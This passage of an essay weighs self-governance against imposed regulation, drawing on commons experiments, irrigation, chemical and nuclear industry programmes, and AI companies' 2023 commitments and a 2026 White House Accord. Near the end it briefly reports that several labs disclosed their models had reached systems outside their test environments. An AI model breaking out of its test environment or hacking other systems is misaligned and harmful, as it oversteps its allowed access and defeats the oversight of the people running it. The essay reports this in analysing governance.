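Cardenas and colleagues base their claim about motives on another measure, the gap between players' actual choices and their most profitable ones. In the last three rounds before the quota, players took 3.53 months less than their most profitable choice. In the last three rounds under it, the gap was only 1.66 months, and without the unusual group it was close to zero. But the fine changes the most profitable choice. If the other seven players take 34 months between them, the payoff tables make eight months the most profitable choice without the quota and five months with it. A player who takes five months in both cases therefore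 appears to become more selfish under the quota, even though their behaviour hasn't changed.

The researchers could reply that this is what crowding out means. The fine made taking wood more expensive, so a player who cared about the others as much as before would have taken less. That inference is reasonable if villagers weighed the fine as the model assumes, but a player who ignored a 1 in 16 risk would produce the same data without caring any less about the others. No group continued under the old rules, so the experiment cannot show whether restraint would have faded with time anyway. Restraint had been fairly stable in the first stage, though, so fatigue is not an obvious explanation.

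### Separating the rule from the conversation

The firewood game compares an imposed rule with a conversation, so it cannot isolate the effect of imposing a rule. Abatayo and Lynham (2016), in *Endogenous vs. exogenous regulations in the commons*, addressed this in a laboratory by having some groups choose exactly the same regulations that were imposed on others. Both kinds of group took equal amounts from the shared resource. Weak outside regulation also did no worse than no regulation once the researchers accounted for a possible flaw in earlier designs.

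Choosing their own rules made a difference only when groups could also talk. Groups that did both differ in two ways from groups that did neither, but talk is the likelier cause because choosing alone made no difference. Much of the apparent damage from outside rules in earlier work may therefore have come from the absence of conversation.

Governments seldom forbid villagers to talk, so it is more practical to ask what happens when they add a rule to a group that already talks. *Centralized and Decentralized Management of Local Common Pool Resources* (Velez, Murphy and Stranlund, 2006) tested this with 300 people in three Colombian fishing regions. Groups of five played ten rounds without a quota or conversation, then ten more with conversation, a weakly enforced quota, or both. The experiment used two sizes of fine in each region, which gave six comparisons between conversation alone and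 conversation with a quota. Adding the quota reduced fishing in three comparisons, made no difference in one, and increased fishing in two.

With only four groups for each arrangement in each region, some of this variation may be chance. Still, every arrangement, including quotas without talk, reduced fishing compared with no rules. Velez and her co-authors concluded that nobody can predict the effect of adding regulation without knowing the community. They suggested that regulation helped on the Pacific coast because environmental officials and well-organised residents had a good working relationship.

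*Does Government Regulation Complement Existing Community Efforts to Support Cooperation?*, by Lopez, Murphy and colleagues, tested directly whether an inspector makes neighbours stop policing each other. The researchers worked with 240 people near Buenaventura, on the same coast, most of them women who gather piangua, a mangrove mollusc. Participants played in groups of five. Each received 25 tokens a round and could keep them or contribute to cleaning the mangroves. The researchers doubled the contributions and divided them equally among the group, so a player got back 0.4 tokens for each one contributed.

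For ten rounds, players could punish one other group member at a cost of three tokens. In some groups the punished player lost five tokens, and in others the player received only a picture of an unhappy face. Contributions averaged about 16 tokens in the groups with token losses and 15 in the groups with the unhappy face. The researchers then added a government rule that everyone must contribute everything. They inspected one of the five players each round and fined violators either one or four tokens for each token withheld.

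Contributions rose above 20 tokens in seven of the eight versions of the experiment, and earnings rose in all of them. With the smaller fine, groups in which players could also fine each other contributed between 21 and 23 tokens on average. That fine should have been too small to deter a selfish player, who gained 0.6 by keeping a token and faced an expected fine of only 0.2.

The group became better at cooperating, while players punished each other less often in seven of the eight versions. They may have thought the inspector made their own monitoring needless, or there may simply have been less to punish. To find out, Lopez and colleagues varied the order of events. Players were less likely to punish low contributors when they learned the result of the inspection before deciding whom to punish than when they had to decide first. So they did leave some of the policing to the inspector,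 though perhaps to avoid punishing the same person twice.

This experiment also had no group that faced the government rule without being able to punish its members, a comparison that would settle the matter. The researchers cite their experiment in another region, where regulation alone produced lower contributions. Contributions were also rising before the rule took effect, but too slowly to explain the jump.

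### A fine that groups could vote for

Advocates of self-governance often claim that people obey a rule better when they helped make it. Pranab Bardhan found that farmers in 48 irrigation communities in southern India were less likely to break rules that farmers had written themselves. But villages that manage to write rules may already be more cooperative, and might have obeyed an official's rules just as well.

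Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, avoided this self-selection problem in an experiment with 276 students at Brown University. The students were put in groups of four and played ten rounds of a two-player prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Mutual cooperation earned each player 50 points and mutual defection 40. If only one player defected, the defector earned 60 and the cooperator 10.

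Each group then voted on a fine that would cut the reward for defecting against a cooperator from 60 points to 48. With the fine, a player does best by cooperating if the partner cooperates, but the risk is worth taking only if the player is at least about 94 per cent sure that the partner will. After the vote, a computer decided at random whether to count it. If the vote did not count, the computer chose at random whether to impose the fine.

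Because everyone had voted, the researchers could compare students who had voted the same way under chosen and imposed fines. Among students who had voted for the fine, 82 per cent cooperated in the next round when their group had chosen it, against 58 per cent when the computer had imposed it. Students who had voted against it cooperated about equally in both cases, at 41 and 42 per cent, although in several later rounds they too cooperated more under a chosen fine.

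Groups that chose the fine cooperated 55 percentage points more than groups that rejected it. Dal Bó and colleagues attribute about 4 of these points to differences between the people in the two sets of groups, 36 to the fine and 14 to the group having chosen it. So most of the benefit came from the fine itself, which an outsider could have imposed.

Members also learn from a successful vote that others in the group want to cooperate, which might explain the 14-point difference. The researchers tested this with another 148 students by telling some groups under an imposed fine that at least two members had voted for it. Cooperation among those who had voted for the fine was 62.5 per cent, well below 82 per cent.

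Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei later confirmed the result in *The Democracy Effect* (2019), using a different statistical method that put the effect of choosing at 13 points. They also looked for the effect in a new experiment, in which 216 students added up numbers for either a flat payment or 25 pence per correct answer. Students whose group had voted for payment by results got about seven more answers right than students who had it imposed on them. But better workers had also been more likely to vote for payment by results. After the researchers corrected for this, the difference shrank to 3.5 answers, which could easily be due to chance.

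In the adding task, nobody's pay depended on anyone else's work. Dal Bó and his co-authors suggest that choosing a rule together may matter only where people's best choice depends on what they expect others to do. This may also be why Abatayo and Lynham found no effect. A weak quota leaves overuse profitable whatever others do, whereas the fine at Brown made cooperation worthwhile for anyone who expected their partner to cooperate.

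The benefit of choosing a rule also depends on choosing a good one. Of the 38 groups whose votes counted, 20 ended up without the fine, some after the computer broke a tied vote.

| Groups in the original experiment | Number | Cooperation in the first round after the vote | Average over the next ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the fine | 18 | 72% | 65% |
| Did not choose the fine | 20 | 18% | 12% |
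| All groups whose vote counted | 38 | 43% | 37% |
| Had the fine imposed | 16 | 50% | 33% |
| Had no fine imposed | 15 | 15% | 11% |

The 18 groups that chose the fine did far better than the 16 that had it imposed. But a government deciding whether to let groups choose must also count the groups that don't choose the fine. Compared with all the groups given a choice, those with an imposed fine cooperated more in the first round and slightly less over all ten, a difference too small to mean much with so few groups. Letting groups decide therefore helped those that wanted to solve their problem but did not change the outcome for the majority.

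### Irrigation in Nepal

Experiments last a few hours, which is too short to show how institutions decay or improve over years. In Nepal, farmers run many irrigation systems themselves and a government agency runs others, so the two kinds can be compared in the field. Wai Fung Lam, a political scientist who worked with Elinor Ostrom, compared about 150 of these systems in *Governing Irrigation Systems in Nepal* (1998) on the physical condition of the works, the supply of water to farmers, and how much the farmers grew. Farmer-run systems did better on all three, even after he allowed for differences in physical setting.

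A later comparison by Lam, Ostrom and others covered 229 systems, 181 run by farmers and 48 by the agency. The researchers rated 14 per cent of the farmer-run systems as in poor condition, compared with 46 per cent of the agency-run ones, even though the agency had engineers and far more money.

Ostrom and Roy Gardner offered an explanation in 1993. Many farmer-run irrigation systems take water from the river behind a rough dam of stones and brushwood, which floods wash away. Farmers near the intake need help from those downstream to rebuild it, so they have a reason to leave them some water. When a government or foreign donor replaces the dam with a concrete one, the upstream farmers no longer need that help, and less water may reach the far end of the canal. Outsiders then weaken the farmers' bargain without imposing a rule or changing anyone's sense of duty.

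The comparison has a serious selection problem. The agency tended to build larger systems, where cooperation is harder whoever is in charge, and often built them where farmers had not managed to build their own. Farmer-run systems that failed may also have disappeared, or passed to the agency, before anyone surveyed them. Lam's adjustments account for differences he could measure, but not for how well the farmers in each place got along before the first canal was built.

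Randomisation can remove this problem, although researchers can rarely randomise a whole institution. *Cooperation in the Commons* evaluated a four-year programme in Namibia that helped randomly selected communities to manage shared grazing land. This outside support strengthened self-governance, and eight of thirteen measures of social life and behaviour showed substantial, lasting improvement. The condition of the land, the productivity of the cattle and household finances did not improve. One possible reason is that the communities could not keep out herds whose owners had not joined and were not bound by their rules.

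### Transplanted laws and French armies

Daniel Berkowitz, Katharina Pistor and Jean-François Richard examined whole legal systems in *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect* (2003), grouping 49 countries by how each got its laws. Some countries developed their own. Others took laws from abroad but adapted them, or had a population that already knew their principles, as British settlers in Australia did. The rest received foreign law with neither advantage.

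The study's measure of legality combined ratings of courts, the rule of law, corruption, and the risks that a government would seize property or break contracts. Countries in the last group scored worse than the others. How a country had received its law mattered more than whether the law was English, French, German or Scandinavian in origin. Countries with weaker legality tended to have lower incomes.

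These results are more about whether a legal code suited a country than whether it was imposed. Many countries copied foreign codes voluntarily, as Latin American states did after independence, and a voluntary copy can suit local conditions as badly as an imposed one. The countries also did not fall into these groups at random. Settlers who already knew English law also brought schooling, capital and trade connections, any of which could have produced better courts. Classifying a country as receptive also takes judgement, and it is hard to keep knowledge of how the country turned out from influencing that judgement.

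The main evidence on the other side comes from the French occupation of parts of Germany after 1792. The French introduced their civil code, equality before the law and freedom of trade, and abolished feudal dues and the guilds. In *The Consequences of Radical Reform* (2011), Daron Acemoglu, Davide Cantoni, Simon Johnson and James Robinson compared 19 German territories that had spent different lengths of time under French control. They used the share of people living in towns as a measure of prosperity, since nobody recorded national income. Towns grew faster in the occupied territories, mainly after 1850, which is evidence against the view that imposed institutions fail because they are imposed.

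France did not choose these territories at random either. It took the lands nearest to it, and the Rhineland had good trade routes and lay close to large coal deposits. Acemoglu and his co-authors answer that France expanded for military and ideological reasons, and that the occupied territories had not been growing faster before the invasion. But the absence of faster growth before the invasion does not rule out an effect of coal. Coal made little difference to German towns before railways and steam power, so it could have produced a lead that appeared only in the mid-nineteenth century.

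Even so, the case counts against any general claim that imposed rules fail. An invading army brought the French code to the Rhineland, but the inhabitants evidently came to see it as their own. After Prussia took over the region in 1815, they defended the code against Prussian attempts to replace it, and it stayed in force until 1900.

The guilds that the French abolished were also self-organised. Their members wrote the rules of each trade, inspected one another's work and punished offenders, so they were well-designed institutions by Ostrom's standards. They also kept competitors out and prices up. Abolishing the guilds crowded out self-governance, but it probably benefited the people they had excluded.

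### From villagers to AI companies

The Colombian players took several rounds to learn that the quota was weakly enforced, and they behaved well in the meantime. A frontier developer's lawyers can work out the expected penalty before a law takes effect, so a weakly enforced law may not bring even a temporary improvement. But frontier developers are also easier to inspect. No government can watch every villager who cuts firewood, whereas an agency could examine every frontier model that a dozen or so companies release. The firewood game therefore gives reason to worry about token enforcement, but it is much weaker evidence about oversight that a company expects to be thorough.

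The theory about motives applies to a company's staff more than to the company itself. Safety researchers who feel responsible for a model may do less once a compliance department is responsible for its safety. But crowding out is most likely when people see a rule as controlling, and employees who have asked for government help are less likely to see it that way. A law can also strengthen the people inside a company who favour caution. A board that delays a profitable release has to justify the cost to investors, which is easier if the law requires the delay and applies to rivals too.

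Developers barely police one another, so an inspector would have little mutual policing to displace. But an inspector might displace the outside evaluators that companies now invite in. Once a company has passed an official test, it could drop these evaluators, even if they examine things the test leaves out. Companies are probably more likely than villagers to treat a legal minimum as a maximum, because investors can ask why a company spends more than the law requires. The experiments don't show whether companies will do this, so the evidence will have to come from their conduct after AI laws take effect.

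Letting participants talk to each other improved cooperation most consistently in these experiments. A government that wanted to support self-governance might therefore achieve more by relaxing competition law for safety agreements than by not intervening.

Giving developers a say in the rules might also help. A lab that would test for longer if its rivals did is in a similar position to the students at Brown, who gained from cooperating only if they trusted their partner. Developers helped draft the European Union's code of practice, which may make them more likely to expect one another to comply. But at Brown a majority could bind the minority, whereas developers cannot outvote one another, and a company that dislikes a joint pledge can decline to sign it.

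The villagers' choices affected only people who took part in the discussion. The same people collected the wood and drank the water, so whatever they agreed was likely to be good for everyone in the game. Free conversation would not have the same effect among the labs in Case B of the five-lab example, which would agree to skip the measure because it mostly benefits the public.

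## Self-governance under the threat of regulation

In Case B of the five-lab example, the labs vote down a safety measure because each of them loses 5 even if all five adopt it. A regulatory threat can change that result if doing nothing would raise each lab's expected loss from new laws by more than 5. All five labs then gain by adopting the measure, although most of the benefit still goes to the public.

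On this view, much self-governance exists because the state might otherwise act. If so, a government could strengthen an industry's rules before passing any of its own, and could weaken them by promising never to legislate. The experiments on crowding out cannot test this, because their players could not prevent an outside rule by behaving well.

### When self-regulation pays

Suppose a statute would cost an industry 100 and has a 50 per cent chance of passing. If the industry does nothing, its expected cost is 50. If it adopts its own rules at a cost of 30, and this cuts the chance of a statute to 10 per cent, its expected cost is 30 for the rules plus 10 for the statute, which is 10 less than if it does nothing.

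Suppose an election brings in a government that dislikes regulation, and the chance of a statute falls to 20 per cent even without self-regulation. Doing nothing then costs 20, while self-regulation costs at least 30. The industry has no reason to keep its rules, even though its products are as dangerous as before.

A threat of regulation can also be too strong to encourage self-governance. If a law is almost certain to pass, the industry may prefer to wait for it rather than spend money on governing itself.

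| | Chance of a statute if the industry does nothing | Chance if it regulates itself | Expected cost of doing nothing | Expected cost of self-regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate threat | 50% | 10% | 50 | 30 + 10 = 40 |
| Weak threat | 20% | 0% at best | 20 | At least 30 |
| Statute almost certain | 90% | 70% | 90 | 30 + 70 = 100 |

With these costs, self-regulation pays only if it reduces the chance of a statute by more than 30 percentage points.

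These sums treat the industry as a single company. Suppose instead that there are five equal companies, and each pays 6 towards the rules and would pay 20 under the statute. If lawmakers will hold off only when all five take part, a company that drops out saves 6 but raises the chance of a statute from 10 to 50 per cent. This adds 8 to its expected costs, so it stays in. But if each company's participation lowers the chance by only 8 percentage points, dropping out saves 6 and adds only 1.6, so the companies drop out. A threat is therefore most effective when lawmakers will hold off only if every company takes part.

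### How much protection a threat produces

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) formally models this reasoning for pollution. Companies first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers see this decision and choose whether to organise and lobby for a stricter legal limit, which the companies lobby against. The companies then produce goods and compete for sales.

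How much a polluting industry must do voluntarily to head off a law depends on how expensive it is for the public to campaign for one. People have to learn how the pollution affects them, agree on what to demand, and pay for the lobbying. Suppose a law would be worth 300 to the public, and a campaign costing 100 would have an even chance of winning it. The expected value of the campaign is then 150 − 100 = 50. If the industry voluntarily does something worth 60, the public does better by accepting it, even though it is worth only a fifth as much as the law.

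The more expensive it is for the public to campaign for regulation, the fewer voluntary measures companies have to offer to prevent a campaign, and they offer none if the public would not campaign anyway. But very cheap campaigning can also end self-regulation, because companies would have to offer so much that they would rather fight the campaign. Maxwell and colleagues therefore warn governments against automatically funding consumer advocates. The funding can persuade an industry to adopt voluntary measures, but it can also replace cheap voluntary measures with a costly political fight that leaves both sides worse off.

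They are otherwise optimistic about self-regulation. They argue that when it prevents a law, companies and consumers usually both do better than they would have done in a political fight. Companies offer it only when it benefits them. Consumers remain free to campaign, and would start from a higher level of protection if they did, so they give up the campaign only when the offer is better. (The proof requires that one side's lobbying has little effect on how well the other side's works.) But consumers who are better off may still have too little protection. Each is tempted to leave the campaigning to others, so even the law they could win would be weaker than the public interest requires, and voluntary measures can be weaker still.

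This argument also assumes that companies cannot reverse their voluntary measures, as when they build cleaner machinery into a factory. But a frontier developer can rewrite its safety policy once campaigners stop campaigning. The argument assumes, too, that the public can see what the measures achieve. If measures that look worth 60 are really worth 20, the public would have done better to campaign.

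### Toxic chemicals in the United States

The three economists tested their model on American factories. From 1987, a federal law required manufacturers to report their releases of several hundred toxic chemicals, and the government published the figures. Between 1987 and 1992, releases of 17 chemicals that no law restricted at the time fell by 40 per cent. Maxwell and his co-authors measured the threat of regulation by the share of each state's population that belonged to two conservation groups. States with a higher share had lower releases per dollar of industrial output.

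Pollution might itself affect how many people join conservation groups, so the researchers used estimates of membership based on factors such as education and voting. But well-educated states that vote Democratic may have cleaner factories for other reasons, including what local customers and employees expect.

Pressure from investors is another possible explanation. Maxwell and his co-authors cite a finding by Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen that companies whose share prices fell most when the figures first came out later cut their emissions more than others in their industries. Shareholders may have feared new laws, but they could equally have feared lawsuits. Because the reporting was compulsory, these companies were also responding to imposed oversight, as well as to the threat of more.

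### Chemical companies after Bhopal

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans' trust in the chemical industry was already falling, and the share with a favourable view of it went from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Most people did not distinguish one company from another. In 1989 the industry's main American trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created a programme called Responsible Care and required all its members to adopt it.

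King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe how little the programme could enforce at first. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The programme's six codes listed more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets. For example, a company had to work continually at reducing waste, but could arguably comply by using less office paper. Companies graded themselves once a year and sent the association the results, signed by the chief executive. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so.

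King and Lenox compared members with non-members using emissions reports from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and judged each plant against others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to belong to the programme, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. The gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for lasting differences between companies, although that method relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period.

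The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members kept improving at their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned public attention towards the companies outside it.

Members might also have improved slowly because dirty companies find it harder to clean up, whether or not they join anything. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, addressed this by looking at each company's other plants. If local politics force Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, Dow has more reason to join Responsible Care, but the pressure in New Jersey does not directly affect its plant in Louisiana. Such differences helped them separate the effect of membership from the type of company that joins. Across 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001, they found no sign that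 membership reduced pollution. In several versions of their analysis, membership raised toxic air pollution by 7 to 9 per cent, which would cancel more than a year of the average plant's progress.

The programme seems to have done better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69 per cent. A different method gave an estimate of only 0.66 accidents. Both estimates show a reduction, but its size is very uncertain.

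Companies had more to gain from preventing accidents than from reducing pollution. An explosion destroys a company's own equipment, injures its staff and makes the news, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours, and slowly. Accidents also hurt other chemical companies. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King) found that this spillover grew after a major crisis in the industry and shrank once the industry had formed a body to regulate itself. Accident prevention therefore resembles Case A of the five-lab example, in which the members gain enough to pay for the measure, while reducing pollution is closer to Case B.

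Weak enforcement is the usual explanation for the disappointing results on pollution, and in 2005 the association tried to correct it by making independent certification compulsory. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, a study of 1,460 facilities between 1995 and 2010, found that certification had no significant effect on accidents. Independent certification evidently does not guarantee safer plants, though it may have improved other things, such as pollution.

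In *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (*Regulation*, 2003), Thomas Lyon, one of the economists who built the model, treats Responsible Care as an attempt to pre-empt regulation. He cites a former president of the association who called the programme the industry's "franchise to operate". But to operate, a company also needs the tolerance of its neighbours and customers. Jennifer Nash, who has studied such codes, observes that trade associations impose them only in industries that the public and government consider unsafe or untrustworthy. Those concerns also make laws more likely, so the timing of Responsible Care cannot show whether the companies feared regulation or the loss of public tolerance.

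### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

American electricity companies responded more forcefully to the March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. That year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to police safety at their plants. Its members elect its board from their own senior executives, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*. The institute is therefore self-organised, but its members have much less freedom than chemical companies had in the early years of Responsible Care.

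INPO sends experienced plant operators to inspect other companies' plants. Jeff Place of INPO explained in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026) that it also collects data on everything from single components to a plant's power output, which executives can use to compare their reactors with the rest of the industry. When reviewers find a serious enough gap, they record it as something the plant must improve.

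The evaluation results stay private but go to the people whose opinion a chief executive cares about. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that chief executives must attend a meeting to discuss the evaluations. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, told the publication that he always knew what was happening at his company's two nuclear units but was less sure about two of its coal-fired ones.

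Operators face financial pressure as well as embarrassment. Under the Price-Anderson Act, American nuclear operators in effect insure one another against a major accident. The blogger Jack Devanney argues that operators realised this only after Three Mile Island, and that it would now be almost impossible to insure a plant outside INPO. He considers the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspectors inept and attributes INPO's success to the operators' shared liability.

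Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the standard study of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), gives the Nuclear Regulatory Commission a larger role. King and Lenox cite Rees's description of the commission as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO had twice shown the commission its assessment of a plant, and in one of these cases the commission ordered a shutdown. An operator that ignored its peers therefore risked a shutdown and the loss of its plant's income.

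The two explanations are compatible. Shared insurance gives every operator a reason to want the others to be safe, even if no new law is coming. The commission deals with an operator that would still rather accept the risk. But Devanney's account suggests that the threat of further regulation was not the only reason for founding INPO, and perhaps not the main one.

Rees judged that INPO had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on Responsible Care, because almost every operator joined at about the same time, leaving no non-members for comparison. The government also tightened its own regulation after Three Mile Island, which may explain some of the reduction. INPO's evaluations are private, so its effect is harder for outsiders to judge. In 1990 two members of Congress asked GAO to examine how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) worked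 with INPO, which led to the report *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991).

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, use lessons from nuclear power and aviation to advise the Frontier Model Forum and similar bodies. They argue that such groups can make good use of AI companies' expertise and resources. But nuclear operators could share information more easily than AI developers can. Regulation limited competition between electricity companies, so an operator lost little by helping another run its plant well. An AI developer that explains its safety methods may also reveal to competitors how it improved its model.

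*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reported in April that several nuclear startups were reluctant to join INPO. In July, TerraPower became the first advanced reactor developer to join (*TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*, Nuclear News, 2026). If companies hesitate to join a body with four decades of experience and a regulator's backing, a new AI association is likely to face at least as much resistance.

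### Inspections and explicit threats

The chemical and nuclear programmes differed in too many ways to show, on their own, which feature mattered most. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examined whether a large number of American industrial plants kept their promises to police their own compliance with environmental law. Plants were more likely to follow through if regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily, and less likely if they had made the promise under an explicit threat of sanctions.

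A manager who signs a promise to escape a penalty has achieved that aim on the day of signing, while inspections give the manager a reason to keep the promise afterwards. The difference between threats and inspections also fits the theory of crowding out, since people who feel forced into a promise may feel less bound by it. Selection could explain part of the result, because regulators presumably threaten the plants they trust least. Short and Toffel found that plants with poor records were also less likely to keep their promises, and concluded that self-regulation cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

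This evidence qualifies the threat model's arithmetic. An industry that wants to avoid a statute has to persuade lawmakers that it has changed, and a public promise may be enough. Whether the industry then spends the 30 to keep that promise depends on whether anyone checks.

### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The text fits the threat explanation well because the companies said they would keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force, so they were at least preparing for a law.

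In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence that each company had done what it promised by the end of 2024. The companies' average score was 53 per cent.

| Company or group | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
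| Apple | 13% |
| Six members of the Frontier Model Forum, average | 74% |
| Ten other companies, average | 41% |

Companies did best on promises that were easy to keep. All 16 published what their models could do, which also helps promote the models. Most got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio, but many of these made no models that produce either. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their model weights, the files that contain a trained model, and none got full marks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government.

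A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, so a company with excellent but secret security could score badly. The wording of the commitments also made scoring difficult. For example, the companies promised "generally" to empower their safety teams and protect children. Two people scored each answer independently, and they disagreed about a quarter of the time before settling on a final score.

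The companies most exposed to new regulation scored highest, as the threat explanation predicts. But they are also among the largest and best-known, with the most staff to write reports and the most reputation to lose. Nobody scored the companies before July 2023, so some of them may have received credit for things they would have done anyway. The White House did not set up a system to monitor what they did.

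A better test would compare the scores before and after the threat of regulation receded. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025 but left the commitments in place. If companies had signed mainly to avoid regulation, they should have put less effort into keeping their promises after that. Wang and colleagues' evidence can't show whether they did, because it stops a few weeks earlier. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause, which it blamed partly on an anti-regulatory climate. This is what we would expect if companies govern themselves less strictly when the threat of regulation is weak, but competition could have led to the same decision.

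### The White House Accord of September 2026

The Accord that six companies signed on 29 September 2026 covers fewer subjects than the 2023 commitments and sets out more clearly who should check what. As The Free Press Journal reports, each company promises four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and use, including whether they break into other systems.
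2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on dates, according to CNA. By 31 December 2026, the companies are to form the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce how they will implement their internal controls. They have until 31 January 2027 to adopt minimum standards for those controls, and will aim to have the board committee review compliance by the same day. The companies will therefore hire their auditors before they have to settle the standards the auditors will use.

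The deadlines make it easier to tell whether a company has kept its word, which was hard to do with the 2023 commitments. Wang and colleagues had also recommended that commitments be tailored to each company's business and that the public be able to verify them. The Accord's commitments are the same for Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, as for OpenAI. The auditors' findings go to the board, but none of the Accord's four layers includes publishing them.

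| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks a company | The company itself | Operators from other companies | An internal team, and an auditor the company chooses |
| Who sees the results | The trade association | Other chief executives, and sometimes the regulator | The company's board committee |
| What happens to a poor performer | Possible expulsion, never used | Peer pressure, insurance trouble, possible action by the regulator | Unspecified |
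| What members share | A reputation | A reputation and the cost of a major accident | A reputation |

The Accord provides for more checking than Responsible Care did in its early years, but it lacks the features that made INPO effective. A chief executive whose company fails an audit does not have to explain the failure to rivals, and no company has to pay for another's accident. The Cato Institute points out that the document also leaves open who decides whether controls are "robust", what sanctions a company could face, and what happens if a new developer never signs.

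Cato does see one route to enforcement, through the Federal Trade Commission, which could act against a company that breaks its public promises. This might give the promises some legal weight without a new statute, but only if the commission can discover a breach and chooses to pursue it.

### Why the companies signed

Several features of the Accord are consistent with an attempt to prevent legislation. Its combination of internal controls and independent audits resembles proposals before Congress, as Cato notes, so the companies were offering much of what legislators had asked for. The Accord also mentions possible later legislation, so the companies still face the threat of a law if they break their commitments.

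But the president was an unlikely source of such a threat. He had resisted calls for new AI safety rules and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves, according to *Infosecurity Magazine*. Lyon observed in *Regulation* that American industries tend to organise their own programmes when they face a strong regulatory threat, whereas governments tend to sponsor voluntary programmes when they cannot or will not regulate. In 1993, for example, the Clinton administration abandoned its planned energy tax and later that year launched voluntary climate programmes. With a president as host and co-signatory, the Accord looks more like those programmes than like Responsible Care.

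OpenAI and Anthropic also fit the pre-emption model badly, because both have asked for binding rules, and Anthropic hoped from the start that its 2023 policy would inform legislation. Lyon describes similar behaviour by the chemical company DuPont. In 1988 it volunteered to stop making chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer, and by 1990 governments had agreed to phase them out. DuPont's promise showed that a phase-out was affordable, and the company profited because it led the market in substitutes. An AI developer that already pays for audits may likewise want a law that makes its rivals pay for them too.

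Some of the six signatories may have signed to encourage a law and others to delay one. A text that commits them to neither would have suited both groups.

The companies also had reason to fear government action without a new statute. In June the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models without any vote in Congress. A company with this in mind could have signed to stay on good terms with the administration, whatever the president thought of new legislation. The threat model can account for this by replacing the cost of a statute with the cost of an order. But the companies' expectations then matter more than any bill, and outsiders cannot observe those expectations.

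Public alarm explains the Accord's timing and some of its wording. The Accord came after months in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed that their models had reached systems outside their test environments, and its promise to stop models from hacking other systems clearly responds to those incidents. Alarm alone would give companies a reason to reassure people quickly, but they could have done that with a simpler statement, and reassurance does not obviously require board committees and auditors.

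Those features would look familiar to investors, who expect a company's directors to oversee its financial auditors in much the same way. OpenAI was preparing to go public when it signed. Cato suggests that the same records would help judges distinguish a reckless company from one that had an accident despite taking care, and that the Accord's controls might become the standard that courts expect of the whole industry. King and Lenox had noticed a problem with this kind of evidence in the chemical industry, where a company could cite its membership of Responsible Care to show that it had not been negligent, even if it had done little.

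These motives should lead to different behaviour in 2027. Companies that signed to avoid a law would do less if Congress lost interest, and might fight hard against a bill to make the Accord law. Companies that signed mainly out of alarm would do less as people forgot the incidents of 2026. Companies worried about investors or lawsuits would keep paying their auditors through a quiet year, because shareholders and courts would still want to see the reports. Short and Toffel's results suggest that companies will be more likely to follow through if they signed freely, but that they will also need regular inspection. The Accord leaves that inspection to auditors the companies hire themselves.

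## Whether the state supplies order or serves the regulated: the case of radio

An outside inspector would remedy the Accord's main weakness, and many people think that inspector should work for the state. They point to four things a state can do that a club of companies cannot. It can bind a developer that never joined, such as the sixth lab in the five-lab example. It can compel companies to hand over information. It can punish a member that leaves the club, because the law still applies to that company. And it can act for people outside the club, who receive most of the benefit in Case B. Wong, in *Regulatory gaps and democratic oversight*, adds that legislatures are slow partly because they must hear many views and answer to voters, whereas the largest companies often lead self-regulation because they can best afford the research and advocacy.

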